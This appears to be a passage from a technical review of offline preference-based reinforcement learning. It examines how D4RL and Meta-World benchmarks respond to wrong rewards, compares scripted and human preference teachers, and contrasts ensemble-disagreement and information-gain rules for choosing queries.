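| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

On hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards gave better policies than the true reward, and far better ones than copying. The negated reward penalises the robot for moving forward and for staying up, yet the policy trained on it hopped forward and stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the recorded runs. On hopper-medium-replay, the wrong rewards still gave better policies than copying, but the true reward gave clearly better ones than the wrong rewards.

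On HalfCheetah, by contrast, the wrong rewards usually did no better than copying. On halfcheetah-medium, for example, CQL scored 57 with the true rewards and about 43 with each of the wrong ones.

The Meta-World results varied by task. CQL's success rate on window-close was 100% with both true and zero rewards, and on drawer-open it was 78% with true rewards and 84% with negated ones. On door-open, its success rate fell from 82% to 7% when zeros replaced the true rewards. But Li and colleagues had changed Meta-World so that an episode ends when the robot succeeds. In the original version, every episode lasts 500 steps, and they note that its data doesn't generally favour good behaviour in this way. Their results are a reason to run the same check on the Meta-World datasets in preference papers, but they don't show that those datasets have the problem.

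### Survival instinct

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to pessimism, which makes the policy avoid actions that would take it outside the data, even many steps later. They call this a *survival instinct*. In hopper-medium, a recorded run ends when the robot falls, so the policy has to keep hopping to stay within the data. Returns in this dataset are also almost proportional to the length of the run. A policy that stays within the data for a long time will tend to do the task, whatever the reward labels are.

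A small grid world shows how this differs from copying. The goal is to reach a key without touching lava. Recorded runs ended as soon as they touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A simple pessimistic algorithm found the key under all three wrong rewards. Behavioural cloning failed because it copies one action at a time without accounting for where it leads.

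The theory behind this has two parts. In the first, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

Here r̃ is the reward in the dataset, whether right or wrong. The second part adds two conditions. The first is that the data must include the states and actions that the best policy would visit. The second is that, for every wrong reward under consideration, any policy that nearly solves the constrained problem must also have a nearly optimal true return. Li and colleagues call the second condition *positive data bias*. If both hold, the learned policy is close to optimal and rarely leaves the data, and the remaining error shrinks as the dataset and the degree of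 pessimism grow.

Positive data bias is a strong assumption. It is close to assuming that staying within the data is enough to do the task, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a given dataset has this property. More surprisingly, pessimism alone keeps the policy within the data. The proofs cover ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but the evidence for AWR, CQL and IQL, which preference papers tend to use, is experimental.

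The theory predicts that the reward matters when a dataset contains many kinds of behaviour, because there are then many ways to stay within the data and the reward has to pick out the good ones. This fits the results on hopper-medium-replay and on the mazes, where the recorded ball travels all over the maze.

Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, trying up to four settings and keeping the one with the highest true score. The results should be read with this in mind, because some information about the true reward reached runs that were supposed to have none. The final results did use new random seeds.

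Second, when training Hopper and Walker2d policies on wrong rewards, they deleted the last step of every run that ended in a fall, but they kept those steps in the main experiments with true rewards. This makes little difference for ATAC, which scored 88.1 on hopper-medium with true rewards and the steps deleted, compared with 84.8 with the steps kept. It makes a large difference for CQL. On walker2d-medium, CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards and the steps kept, and 2.0 with zero rewards and the steps deleted. With true rewards and the steps deleted, it scored 2.1, so the deletion alone is enough to produce the whole drop, and the drop isn't evidence that the reward matters.

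### The same dataset can pass with one algorithm and fail with another

Shin and colleagues' appendix makes it possible to repeat their test with other algorithms, but the percentages there still use the workshop formula. With BCQ, halfcheetah-random has a printed degradation of 133.9%, although the true-reward return was −0.6 and the average-reward return was −1.5. The journal formula gives 0.3%. Applying that formula to all the returns gives the following percentages:

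| Dataset | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87.3 | 80.8 | 31.7 | 75.0 |
| maze2d-medium | 86.3 | 74.2 | 0 | 71.5 |
| flow-merge (traffic) | 57.7 | 93.9 | 0 | 37.0 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 96.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4.6 | 5.8 | 13.5 | 72.9 |
| hopper-random | 0 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 47.7 |
| hopper-medium | 0 | 8.9 | 0 | 0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 1.2 | 36.2 | 0 | 0 |
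| kitchen-complete | 25.0 (as printed) | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Of the 17 datasets, eight pass with CQL, five with BCQ and one with BEAR. The smaller maze is the only dataset that passes with all four algorithms. Its pass with BEAR depends on the formula used, because the printed figure of 10.3% would be a fail.

Halfcheetah-medium-replay shows how large the disagreement can be. Replacing the true rewards with their average lowers the return from 4,138 to 3,935 with AWR, but from 5,603 to 1,145 with CQL. Replacing them with zeros lowers the CQL return to −512. The dataset therefore looks useless for testing reward models when judged by the AWR results, but one of the best when judged by the CQL results.

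Changing the settings of a single algorithm can matter almost as much. Li and colleagues also ran CQL on halfcheetah-medium-replay, and replacing the rewards with zeros lowered its score only from 48.2 to 34.2, or from a return of about 5,700 to about 3,970. The two papers agree closely on the true-reward result but differ by about 4,500 in return on the zero-reward result. Tuning is a likely reason. Li and colleagues' search selected the weakest available pessimism setting for the true rewards and the strongest for the zeros, and strong pessimism pushes CQL towards copying the data. Shin and colleagues used the same recommended settings throughout.

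The kitchen percentages also can't be reproduced from the main table, because it gives returns to only one decimal place. For kitchen-complete, the true and zero rewards both have a printed return of 0.3, which would mean a degradation of 0%. Rounding could explain this, since unrounded returns of 0.333 and 0.25 would give the printed 25%. Rounding can't explain kitchen-mixed, where the printed return is 0.5 for the average reward and 0.3 for the true reward. The degradation should therefore be zero, but the table gives 16.7%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Kitchen-complete passes only with AWR, and readers can't check its figures from the table, so it and halfcheetah-random are the weakest members of the main comparison.

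A paper that trains its policies with IQL needs a control that trains IQL on wrong rewards, at the same settings as its other experiments. Shin and colleagues didn't test IQL, but Li and colleagues did. On hopper-medium, IQL scored 57 with the true rewards and between 53 and 63 with the wrong ones, so an IQL score on that dataset is very weak evidence about a reward model.

### Passing the test is not enough

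If a dataset passes the degradation test with the right algorithm and sensible settings, then learning a good policy from it requires some information about the reward. The test doesn't check whether the dataset can separate good reward models from mediocre ones, which a benchmark must also do to rank reward-learning methods.

In the larger maze, the return is 134.6 with the true rewards and at most 44.8 without them. A partly correct reward could give any return in between. Perhaps any reward that peaks near the target gives a return of 130. The maze would then separate useless reward models from all the others, but any difference a researcher measured between two decent ways of choosing questions would be noise.

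*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty on 12 D4RL datasets, with a budget of 60 questions. The resulting reward models differed in how well they predicted held-out answers, but the IQL policies trained on them converged to similar returns, level with or slightly below those of a policy trained on the true rewards. Either all the reward models were good enough, or IQL didn't need a good one on these datasets. Comparing these policies with one that IQL learns from zero rewards can help decide between the two explanations.

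The test can also reject a dataset that has some use. In Li and colleagues' experiments on halfcheetah-medium-expert, CQL scored 75.2 with the true rewards and 81.2 with all rewards set to zero, so the degradation is zero. With the negated rewards, it scored 42.4. A reward model that reverses the true rewards would therefore do badly on this dataset, even though one that outputs only zeros does fine.

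A reward model trained on a handful of answers will probably be right in some states and wrong in others. Replacing the reward with zeros or a constant doesn't imitate that pattern. Random rewards don't either, because the noise has the same average at every state and action, so with enough data it should act much like a constant. Of the replacements in the two papers, only the negated reward is actively misleading, and it is misleading in every state.

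A better control would make the reward worse in steps. One could train reward models on 1,000, 100 and 10 answers, or mix the true reward with growing amounts of a wrong one, and check that the policies get worse as the reward does. The differences between policies would also have to be larger than the spread between random seeds. Shin and colleagues' learning curves do part of this by showing how the return changes as the number of answers grows.

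Since 2023, researchers have mostly responded by changing the data. Choi and colleagues built new datasets for LiRE, and Yang, Hsu and colleagues evaluated mainly on the Control Suite to avoid the survival instinct in D4RL. Their choice fits the theory, since recordings of exploration without a task contain many ways to stay within the data, and few of them involve doing any particular task well. But this argument is based on where the data came from, whereas a zero-reward run would measure the effect directly with a little extra training.

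## Who answers the questions: scripted teachers and people

In nearly all experiments on these benchmarks, a scripted teacher answers preference questions by comparing the segments' total true rewards. It can answer thousands of questions in a second, so researchers can repeat an experiment across many tasks and random seeds. But it can also answer questions that a person would find hard or impossible, and some rules for choosing questions may produce more of these hard questions than others.

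### Ties and wrong answers

Most scripted teachers have at most two settings, a tie threshold δ and an error rate ε. If R¹ and R² are the true summed rewards of the two segments, the teacher works as follows:

1. If |R¹ − R²| is smaller than δ, answer "tie" (y = 0.5).
2. Otherwise, choose the segment with the larger sum (y = 1 or y = 0).
3. With probability ε, replace the answer with a wrong one.

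Shin and colleagues used neither setting. Their teacher always preferred the segment with the higher return, however small the difference.

Choi and colleagues set the tie threshold to 12.5 on Meta-World. Rewards there run from 0 to 10 per step, so the rewards in a 25-step segment sum to between 0 and 250. Their teacher therefore labels two segments as tied when their sums differ by less than 5% of that range, or an average of 0.5 per step.

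Yang, Hsu and colleagues made the threshold depend on the dataset, so that two segments tie if their average rewards per step differ by less than 5% of the dataset's average reward. They dropped this rule for the four tasks in which a point moves through a maze, because rewards are so sparse that even a tiny threshold would turn most answers into ties. On those tasks the teacher compares the summed rewards directly, even when a person would probably judge the two clips equally aimless.

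The papers also define wrong answers differently. In Choi and colleagues' noise tests, an error always reverses a preference, and it turns a tie into a preference for one side. In Yang, Hsu and colleagues' appendix, an error turns a preference into either its reverse or a tie, though their main text describes errors simply as flips. If reversals and ties are equally likely, an error rate of 20% reverses only 10% of preferences, so the same error rate can do quite different amounts of damage in the two papers.

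### B-Pref's imperfect teachers

These settings come from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for online preference-based RL. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether methods that work with a perfect teacher also work with a more human one. Their teacher starts from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra parameters:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\big)}$$

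Here r is the true reward and H is the segment's length. The benchmark changes one part of the teacher at a time:

| Imperfection | Parameter | What the teacher does | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent judgement | β | Chooses at random when β = 0 and always picks the larger sum as β grows without limit | β = 1 |
| Short memory | γ | Gives less weight to earlier steps in the clip | γ = 0.9 |
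| Mistakes | ε | Reverses its answer with a fixed probability | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipped questions | δ_skip | Refuses to answer if both sums are below the threshold | 10% of the policy's average |
| Ties | δ_equal | Calls the clips equal if the sums differ by less than the threshold | 10% of the policy's average |

The last two thresholds are 10% of the current policy's average reward over a stretch as long as the segment. They rise as the policy improves, so a difference that counts early in training may be treated as a tie later.

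An offline learner has no changing policy from which to calculate this average. Choi and colleagues assumed a medium-level policy that earns 5 points per step, which gives 25 × 5 × 0.1 = 12.5. Yang, Hsu and colleagues used the dataset's average reward, and 5% instead of 10%.

Lee and colleagues found that mistakes were especially damaging to the online methods they tested. Later offline papers mostly kept the ties and mistakes but left out the teacher whose consistency depends on how different the clips are. That teacher is probably the most important one to keep for studying query rules.

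### What a perfect teacher hides

The usual disagreement score is p(1−p), where p is the share of reward models that score the first segment higher. It peaks at 0.25, when the models are evenly split. Reward models can disagree for two very different reasons.

Suppose the true sums of two segments differ by 0.1, and the models' estimates of this difference scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 54% of the models vote for the better segment, and the score is 0.248. For another pair, the true difference is 3, but the models had little training data on the states involved, so their estimates scatter with a standard deviation of 10. About 62% vote for the better segment, and the score is 0.236.

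A disagreement rule would ask about the first pair. A perfect teacher would answer correctly for either pair, so this choice does no harm. But a person who chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula would pick the better segment 52% of the time in the first pair and 95% in the second, so their answer about the first pair would be nearly random.

Fixed error rates don't capture this problem. A teacher that makes mistakes 10% of the time is right 90% of the time on both the easy pair and the hard one, so a rule that favours hard questions doesn't get more wrong answers. With B-Pref's teacher at β = 1, it would. A tie threshold falls between these cases. The teacher declares a tie when it can't separate the clips, so the reward model learns that their sums are close but not which behaviour is better.

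Choi and colleagues tried using disagreement to choose segments for their method, LiRE, and it hurt performance on one of three tasks. They suggest that disagreement may have selected too many similar segments that were hard to tell apart. The teacher in this experiment made no mistakes, but it did declare ties.

The noise tests by Choi and colleagues and by Yang, Hsu and colleagues don't show how well a disagreement rule works when some answers are wrong. Choi and colleagues compared LiRE with an ordinary reward model trained on random pairs, at error rates up to 30%. LiRE builds a ranked list by asking where each new segment belongs, then trains on every pair that the list implies. Its success rate fell less than the ordinary model's, even though one wrong answer can put a segment in the wrong part of the list and create many wrong pairs. On lever-pull, LiRE with 30% errors did better than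 the ordinary model with none.

LiRE was more sensitive to the tie threshold. It did better with a smaller threshold, and its advantage on button-press-topdown nearly disappeared when Choi and colleagues doubled the threshold to 25. A larger threshold produces more ties, so the list has fewer levels and implies fewer preferences. The size of LiRE's lead therefore depends partly on how small a difference the researchers set the scripted teacher to detect, and nobody has measured how small a difference people can detect in these clips.

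Yang, Hsu and colleagues raised the error rate to 20% on tasks with a four-legged robot. Their method's performance declined gradually but stayed above that of the disagreement baseline, the best competing method on these tasks. However, they plot the baseline as a flat line, so the comparison doesn't show how much the same errors would lower its performance.

### Datasets of human answers

Replacing the program with people takes more work, but two groups have published collections of answers that others can reuse. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected theirs for *Preference Transformer*, a reward model that considers the earlier part of a segment when it scores a step. They gathered between 100 and 1,000 answers per dataset from people familiar with the tasks rather than from crowdworkers. The datasets cover AntMaze, simulated walking robots and robot arms.

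They also compared human answers with scripted ones and argued that a scripted teacher can miss the context of a behaviour. In AntMaze, for instance, any two clips in which the robot doesn't reach the goal have equal true rewards, even if the robot is walking towards the goal in one and has fallen on its back in the other.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected answers on a larger scale. It includes an annotation platform and crowdsourced labels for more than 30 tasks, covering over 15 million recorded steps. To improve quality, the researchers gave annotators worked examples and checked their answers against expert labels. Policies trained on the crowd's answers were competitive with those trained on hand-designed rewards. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, though, such a result is weak evidence without a zero-reward control.

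Yang, Hsu and colleagues tested three methods on existing human answers. Two of their three datasets come from Adroit Pen, in which a simulated hand turns a pen to a target orientation. The third dataset comes from Choi and colleagues' button-pressing task.

| Recorded behaviour | Human answers | DPPO | LiRE | Yang, Hsu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human demonstrations | 100 | 76.3 | 4.5 | 70.2 |
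| Pen, a policy trained to copy people | 100 | 75.1 | 14.4 | 89.0 |
| Button-press-topdown | 200 | 50.4 | 70.0 | 71.2 |

The pen results are returns and the button results are success rates. In the first and last rows, the two best methods differ by less than the spread between random seeds, so the results don't show which is better. LiRE's failure on the pen tasks is clearer. Yang, Hsu and colleagues attribute it to LiRE needing segments that appear in several comparisons, which it normally gets by choosing the questions itself.

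For a similar reason, they left out the disagreement baseline and CLARIFY, another method that selects its own questions. The people had already answered questions about a fixed set of pairs, so there were no answers for any other pairs these methods might select.

### Why fixed answers are a poor test of a query rule

If a method uses all 200 answers in a dataset, choosing questions by disagreement or at random gives the reward model the same training data.

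A researcher can instead hide the answers in a collection and reveal only those to the few questions each rule selects. This works better if the collection is much larger than the budget, but the rule can still choose only from that collection. With a budget of 15 questions, selecting by disagreement takes the top 15% of a pool of 100 but the top 0.015% of 100,000 candidate pairs. Questions in that top 0.015% may be much more informative or much harder for a person to judge, and a test on the small pool could miss either effect.

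How researchers assembled the pool also affects the comparison between query rules. If annotators could skip questions, the hardest pairs may be missing, and a rule that tends to choose them looks better than it should. If another query rule chose the pairs, its choices limit which pairs the other rules can select. The fairest approach is to let each rule search the whole recording and have people answer the questions it picks.

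### Six people and a maze

Shin and colleagues ran a pilot study with human answers to compare choosing questions by disagreement with choosing them at random. Six participants taught a policy to reach a target in the medium-sized maze. Retraining the ensemble between questions took too long for a live session, so each person first answered 100 random questions. The researchers then trained policies on 15 of these answers, chosen either at random or by a query rule.

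The returns below can be compared with 134.6 for a policy trained on the true rewards:

| Answers from | Random questions | Disagreement | Random minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 118.60 | 114.98 | 3.62 |
| Person 2 | 119.81 | 114.40 | 5.41 |
| Person 3 | 118.68 | 114.39 | 4.29 |
| Person 4 | 123.21 | 121.97 | 1.24 |
| Person 5 | 116.29 | 118.87 | −2.58 |
| Person 6 | 121.88 | 121.89 | −0.01 |
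| All six, pooled | 122.5 | 122.6 | −0.1 |

Random questions did better for four of the six people, disagreement did better for one, and the two methods tied for the other. Shin and colleagues report averages of 119.75 for random questions and 117.25 for disagreement, but the six disagreement scores average 117.75, so the gap is 2.0 instead of 2.5.

The paper's main text says that disagreement performed best, but this holds only when people's answers are pooled, and the lead is just 0.1. When each person's answers are used separately, disagreement trails by about 2 points on the paper's normalised scale. With scripted answers in the same maze, it led by about 15 points on that scale.

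Shin and colleagues suggest that the small pools caused this. A rule has more choice among 600 pooled questions than among 100, and far more in the full recording. The pooled result is consistent with this explanation, but also with an effect of human error, since disagreement may have chosen pairs that people found hard to judge. The study can't separate the two explanations because it changes both the teacher and the number of available questions. Having the scripted teacher judge the same 100 pairs per person would have helped, because only the answers would differ.

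The sample is also too small to show that random questions are better. The difference between the two rules averages 2.0, but it varies so much from person to person that the standard error is about 1.2. If that variation is typical, a study would need about 20 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The pilot gives stronger evidence for the method as a whole. With 15 human answers, both rules closed most of the gap between a random policy, which scored 44.8, and the policy trained on true rewards. All six people also trained a policy to move a ball in counter-clockwise circles in an open area.

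### One person and a button

Choi and colleagues had the method choose questions while a person was answering them. One of the researchers gave 200 answers for each of three ways of choosing questions, on a new button-press-topdown dataset. The first used independent random pairs. The second, SeqRank, compared each new segment with one from earlier in the sequence. The third, LiRE, built two ranked lists from 100 answers each.

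They trained reward models with two formulas for turning summed rewards into choices. One was the usual Bradley-Terry formula with exponentials. The other drops the exponentials, so that the chance of choosing a segment is its share of the two summed rewards. The resulting success rates were:

| Formula | Random pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 38.0% | 40.9% | 78.3% |
| Linear | 43.3% | 74.1% | 90.7% |

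LiRE roughly doubled the success rate of random pairs under both formulas. This is good evidence that how questions are organised can matter when a real person answers them. LiRE is also practical in a live session, because choosing the next comparison within a list depends on the previous answer and doesn't require retraining an ensemble.

All 600 answers came from one person, who was also an author and knew how the methods worked. The spread over seeds reflects differences in training, so it can't show how much the result would vary between people. The experiment supports LiRE's way of asking questions but doesn't test the standard disagreement rule, because no arm used it.

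### Fifteen people and five Atari games

The largest of these studies is in *OPRIDE*, where Yang, Hu and colleagues recruited 15 people with gaming experience. Each person compared 50 pairs of clips per game in Pong, Breakout, Q*bert, Seaquest and Asterix. The learner worked from images of the screen, whereas in the robot experiments it received positions and speeds as numbers. The questions were selected by OPRIDE's own rule, which looks for pairs on which its value estimates disagree about how much better one clip is than the other.

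| Game | Disagreement baseline | Preference Transformer | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 9.6 | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| Breakout | 125.9 | 79.9 | 256.7 |
| Q*bert | 7,924.6 | 7,482.9 | 13,535.2 |
| Seaquest | 2,784.1 | 2,538.3 | 3,478.4 |
| Asterix | 164.9 | 155.8 | 426.9 |

In every game, OPRIDE's scores are between 1.25 and 2.6 times those of the disagreement baseline. Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that their way of choosing questions works with human answers, and that lowering the discount factor where value estimates are uncertain helps with human errors.

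OPRIDE changes both the questions and the policy training, and the Atari study has no version that changes only one of them, so it can't separate their effects. It also doesn't train the same learner on random questions, so it can't show how many answers either query rule saves.

More seriously, Yang, Hu and colleagues don't say which questions the baselines used. If every method learned from the pairs that OPRIDE selected, the disagreement baseline didn't use its own rule to choose questions, and the scores compare ways of learning from the same answers. If the baseline chose its own pairs, people must have answered those too, but the paper describes only OPRIDE's questions.

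It is also unclear how many answers were used to train each policy. Fifteen people giving 50 answers each would produce 750 per game if they all answered questions about every game, compared with a budget of ten in the robot experiments. Yang, Hu and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with each other or with the game's score. Without those figures, it is hard to know how noisy the answers were, or whether OPRIDE's questions were easier to answer than those a disagreement rule would have chosen.

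## Disagreement among reward models as a rule for choosing questions

The usual way to choose questions in offline preference-based RL is to train several reward models on the same answers, then ask about the pair of segments on which they disagree most. Some of the models must be wrong about that pair, and the answer shows which. An answer that all the models already predict will probably add little.

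### The rule step by step

In OPRL, Shin and colleagues use seven networks that start from different random weights. The procedure is:

1. Ask about a few pairs of segments drawn at random.
2. Train all seven networks on the answers.
3. Draw many candidate pairs from the recording.
4. For each candidate, have every network add up its predicted rewards over both segments and vote for the one with the larger sum.
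5. Score the pair by p(1−p), where p is the share of networks that voted for the first segment.
6. Ask about the pair with the highest score (on HalfCheetah, about the top ten) and add the answer to the training set.
7. Train the networks further and go back to step 3, until the label budget runs out.

The score p(1−p) is the variance of a variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A unanimous vote scores 0; a 6–1 vote, 6/49 (0.12); a 5–2 vote, 10/49 (0.20); and a 4–3 vote, 12/49 (0.24).

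Seven networks can produce only these four scores, so a large pool will usually contain many pairs tied for first place, which the rule can't rank. With three networks, every split vote is 2–1 and scores 2/9, so the rule can discard the unanimous pairs but can't rank the rest.

### What a vote leaves out

A vote records which segment a network rates higher but not by how much. Suppose two pairs both get a 4–3 vote. For the first pair, four networks give the first segment a 0.55 chance of winning and three give it 0.45. For the second pair, the chances are 0.95 and 0.05. The vote rule gives both pairs a score of 12/49, although every network's probability is close to 0.5 for the first pair and close to 0 or 1 for the second.

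*Information gain* separates them. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start from the expected fall in uncertainty about a model's parameters θ once the learner has the answer y to a question x:

$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, x, D]\big]$$

D is the set of answers so far and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy is h(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p). It is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or 0.693, when both answers are equally likely. (The unit is the nat, and 0.693 nats make one bit.)

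Using this formula directly would mean updating the model for each possible answer to each candidate question, or 20,000 updates for 10,000 pairs. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by rearranging it into an equivalent form that needs only predictions about the answer:

$$H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]$$

With seven networks that predict probabilities p₁ to p₇ and have average p̄, this becomes

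$$h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} h(p_i)$$

The gain is large when the networks are uncertain as a group but each is confident on its own. For the pair with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the gain is 0.693 − 0.688, or about 0.005 nats. For the pair with 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.685 − 0.199, or about 0.49 nats, roughly a hundred times as much. A 6–1 vote with six networks at 0.95 and one at 0.05 has a gain of 0.27 nats, but the vote rule would still rank it below the 4–3 split with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45.

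The vote rule still ranks pairs in the same order as information gain for a teacher who always picks the segment with the larger summed reward, however small the difference. Shin and colleagues' scripted teacher does this. In their version of information gain, they multiply the summed rewards by a factor β before turning them into probabilities. As β grows, every pᵢ moves to 0 or 1, the second term vanishes, and the gain becomes h(p), where p is again the share of votes. This ranks pairs in the same order as p(1−p). People are less consistent than the scripted teacher, so the two rules should differ more when people answer the questions.

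### Disagreement and close calls

The second term of the formula also helps distinguish a lack of data from a near tie. In the earlier example of two pairs, with true sums 0.1 and 3 apart, the vote rule ranked the close pair slightly higher. If the teacher chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the information gain is about 0.09 nats for the close pair and 0.54 for the other, so ranking by information gain puts the other pair well ahead.

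Some methods instead use the entropy of a single model's prediction, which can't make this distinction. Houlsby and colleagues describe toy problems in which entropy-based selection kept choosing points near the decision boundary or in noisy regions. Information gain avoids this only if the networks' probabilities are realistic. If all seven networks are overconfident, a close call will look like a useful question.

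### Several rules with one name

Papers use "disagreement" for at least three calculations. Shin and colleagues use the variance of the models' votes, a method they attribute to Christiano and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues say they had each model predict the winner of each pair and chose the pairs whose predictions varied most, but this description also fits a rule based on predicted probabilities.

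*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines disagreement this way, also following Christiano and colleagues. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) presents an online method that relabels the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. It describes the disagreement rule as choosing pairs with high variance "across ensemble reward models", which could mean variance in votes, probabilities or rewards.

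The third calculation takes the variance of the predicted reward gap, which is the difference between the two segments' summed rewards. OPRIDE's rule is similar, but it uses value estimates instead of reward models.

The table shows the results of applying these rules, as well as single-model entropy and information gain, to five imaginary pairs of segments, using predictions from seven networks for each pair. In the last row, all seven networks predict a higher reward for the first segment, but four predict a gap of 4 and three predict a gap of 10.

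| Pair | Chance that the first segment wins | Variance of votes | Variance of probabilities | Variance of reward gap | Average single-model entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant split | 0.55 (four), 0.45 (three) | 0.245 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| Confident split | 0.95 (four), 0.05 (three) | 0.245 | 0.198 | 8.5 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| One confident dissenter | 0.95 (six), 0.05 (one) | 0.122 | 0.099 | 4.2 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
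| Agreed near-tie | 0.51 (seven) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Agreed winner, disputed margin | 0.98 (four), 0.99995 (three) | 0 | 0.0001 | 8.8 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The variance of probabilities is the closest of these to information gain. When the probabilities differ only slightly, the gain is approximately their variance divided by 2p̄(1−p̄), so the two rank pairs similarly unless p̄ is close to 0 or 1. The variance of the reward gap is highest for the last pair, where the networks disagree about the size of the gap but an answer would only confirm the winner.

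Single-model entropy is highest for the two pairs on which the networks are least sure. Information gain subtracts this entropy, so single-model entropy favours the questions that information gain discounts. These differences affect how far results carry over between papers. A finding that the variance of probabilities beats random choice doesn't show that the variance of votes would, because the vote rule gives the hesitant split and the confident split the same score.

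### Ensembles and dropout

Training seven networks takes about seven times as much computation as training one. Shin and colleagues also tried *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. They trained a single network with dropout in its last layer, then ran each segment through it 30 times with different units switched off. Either disagreement or information gain can be calculated from the 30 outputs, just as from the outputs of separate models.

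Networks in an ensemble can learn different features of the behaviour, whereas the 30 dropout passes share every layer before the last, so they mostly differ in how they combine the same features. If the shared layers can't distinguish a clockwise lap from a counter-clockwise one, none of the passes can, so all 30 may agree.

The published tests give little indication of how many networks are enough. Shin and colleagues used disagreement to choose questions on the hopper-medium dataset and obtained returns of 1,025 with three networks, 1,116 with seven and 1,100 with fourteen. But a constant reward gave 1,193 there, so these returns are a poor measure of the quality of the questions. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found stable results with three, five and seven reward models, but it used their disagreement as a bonus to encourage an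 online agent to explore, not to choose the questions.

### Query by committee

Choosing questions by disagreement is older than deep learning. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) trains an even number of models on the same examples, then asks for the label of an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative.

Their simplest example is a guessing game. The teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner can name a number and ask whether the secret is higher or lower. The answers narrow the secret to an interval. Each committee member is a random guess from this interval, and a number that splits a large committee evenly is close to the interval's midpoint. Asking about that number halves the interval and provides one bit of information. After ten such questions, the interval has a length of 1/1,024. Ten random questions leave an average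 length of 1/6, because most of them fall outside the remaining interval, where the learner already knows the answer.

Seung and colleagues also studied the perceptron, a simple linear classifier. Its error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples when they were random, but eventually fell exponentially when a committee chose them. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) proved more generally that error falls exponentially with a committee of two if the information gained per question stays above some positive amount, and showed that this condition holds for a class of smooth functions with a threshold.

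These results are a good reason to try disagreement on reward models, but they rely on three assumptions:

- The teacher makes no mistakes.
- Some setting of the model's weights reproduces the teacher's answers exactly.
- The committee is a random sample of all the models consistent with the answers so far.

A scripted teacher that never errs satisfies the first condition, and a large network may come close to satisfying the second. The third is doubtful, because training seven networks from different starting weights doesn't sample evenly from all the reward functions that fit the answers.

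The advantage also appears only once there are enough examples. In the perceptron experiments, choosing examples with a committee of two worked hardly better than choosing them at random while there were few examples per weight. Shin and colleagues' maze experiments use 10 or 15 answers to train networks with about 177,000 weights each. The comparison is loose because large networks don't learn like perceptrons, but the exponential rate describes learning from many questions and can't be assumed for the first dozen.

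### Results from online training

Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep RL in 2017. They trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this "a crude approximation" to choosing questions by how much the answers would help. They compared it with random choice, using 700 scripted answers and five runs per robot task, and about 5,500 answers and three runs per Atari game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made performance worse.

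The design isolates the effect of question choice well, because the version with random questions still averaged the rewards of several models and so kept the other benefit of an ensemble. A separate version used one model and random questions.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), several of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, dropped the rule in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They wrote that they would ideally choose clips by uncertainty, but that the ensemble estimates hadn't improved on random choice and had slowed the reward model's updates. They therefore drew clips at random for their nine Atari games.

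The PEBBLE experiments gave more encouraging results on one robot. On Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, disagreement and single-model entropy both beat random choice with 1,400 answers and ten runs. Neither rule beat random choice on two simpler robots, Walker and Cheetah.

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues returned to Quadruped with 1,000 and 2,000 answers, again over ten runs. They compared six rules: random choice, disagreement, entropy, coverage (picking pairs that are as unlike each other as possible), and coverage combined with either disagreement or entropy. Disagreement and entropy did best. Coverage alone did no better than random choice and slowed selection.

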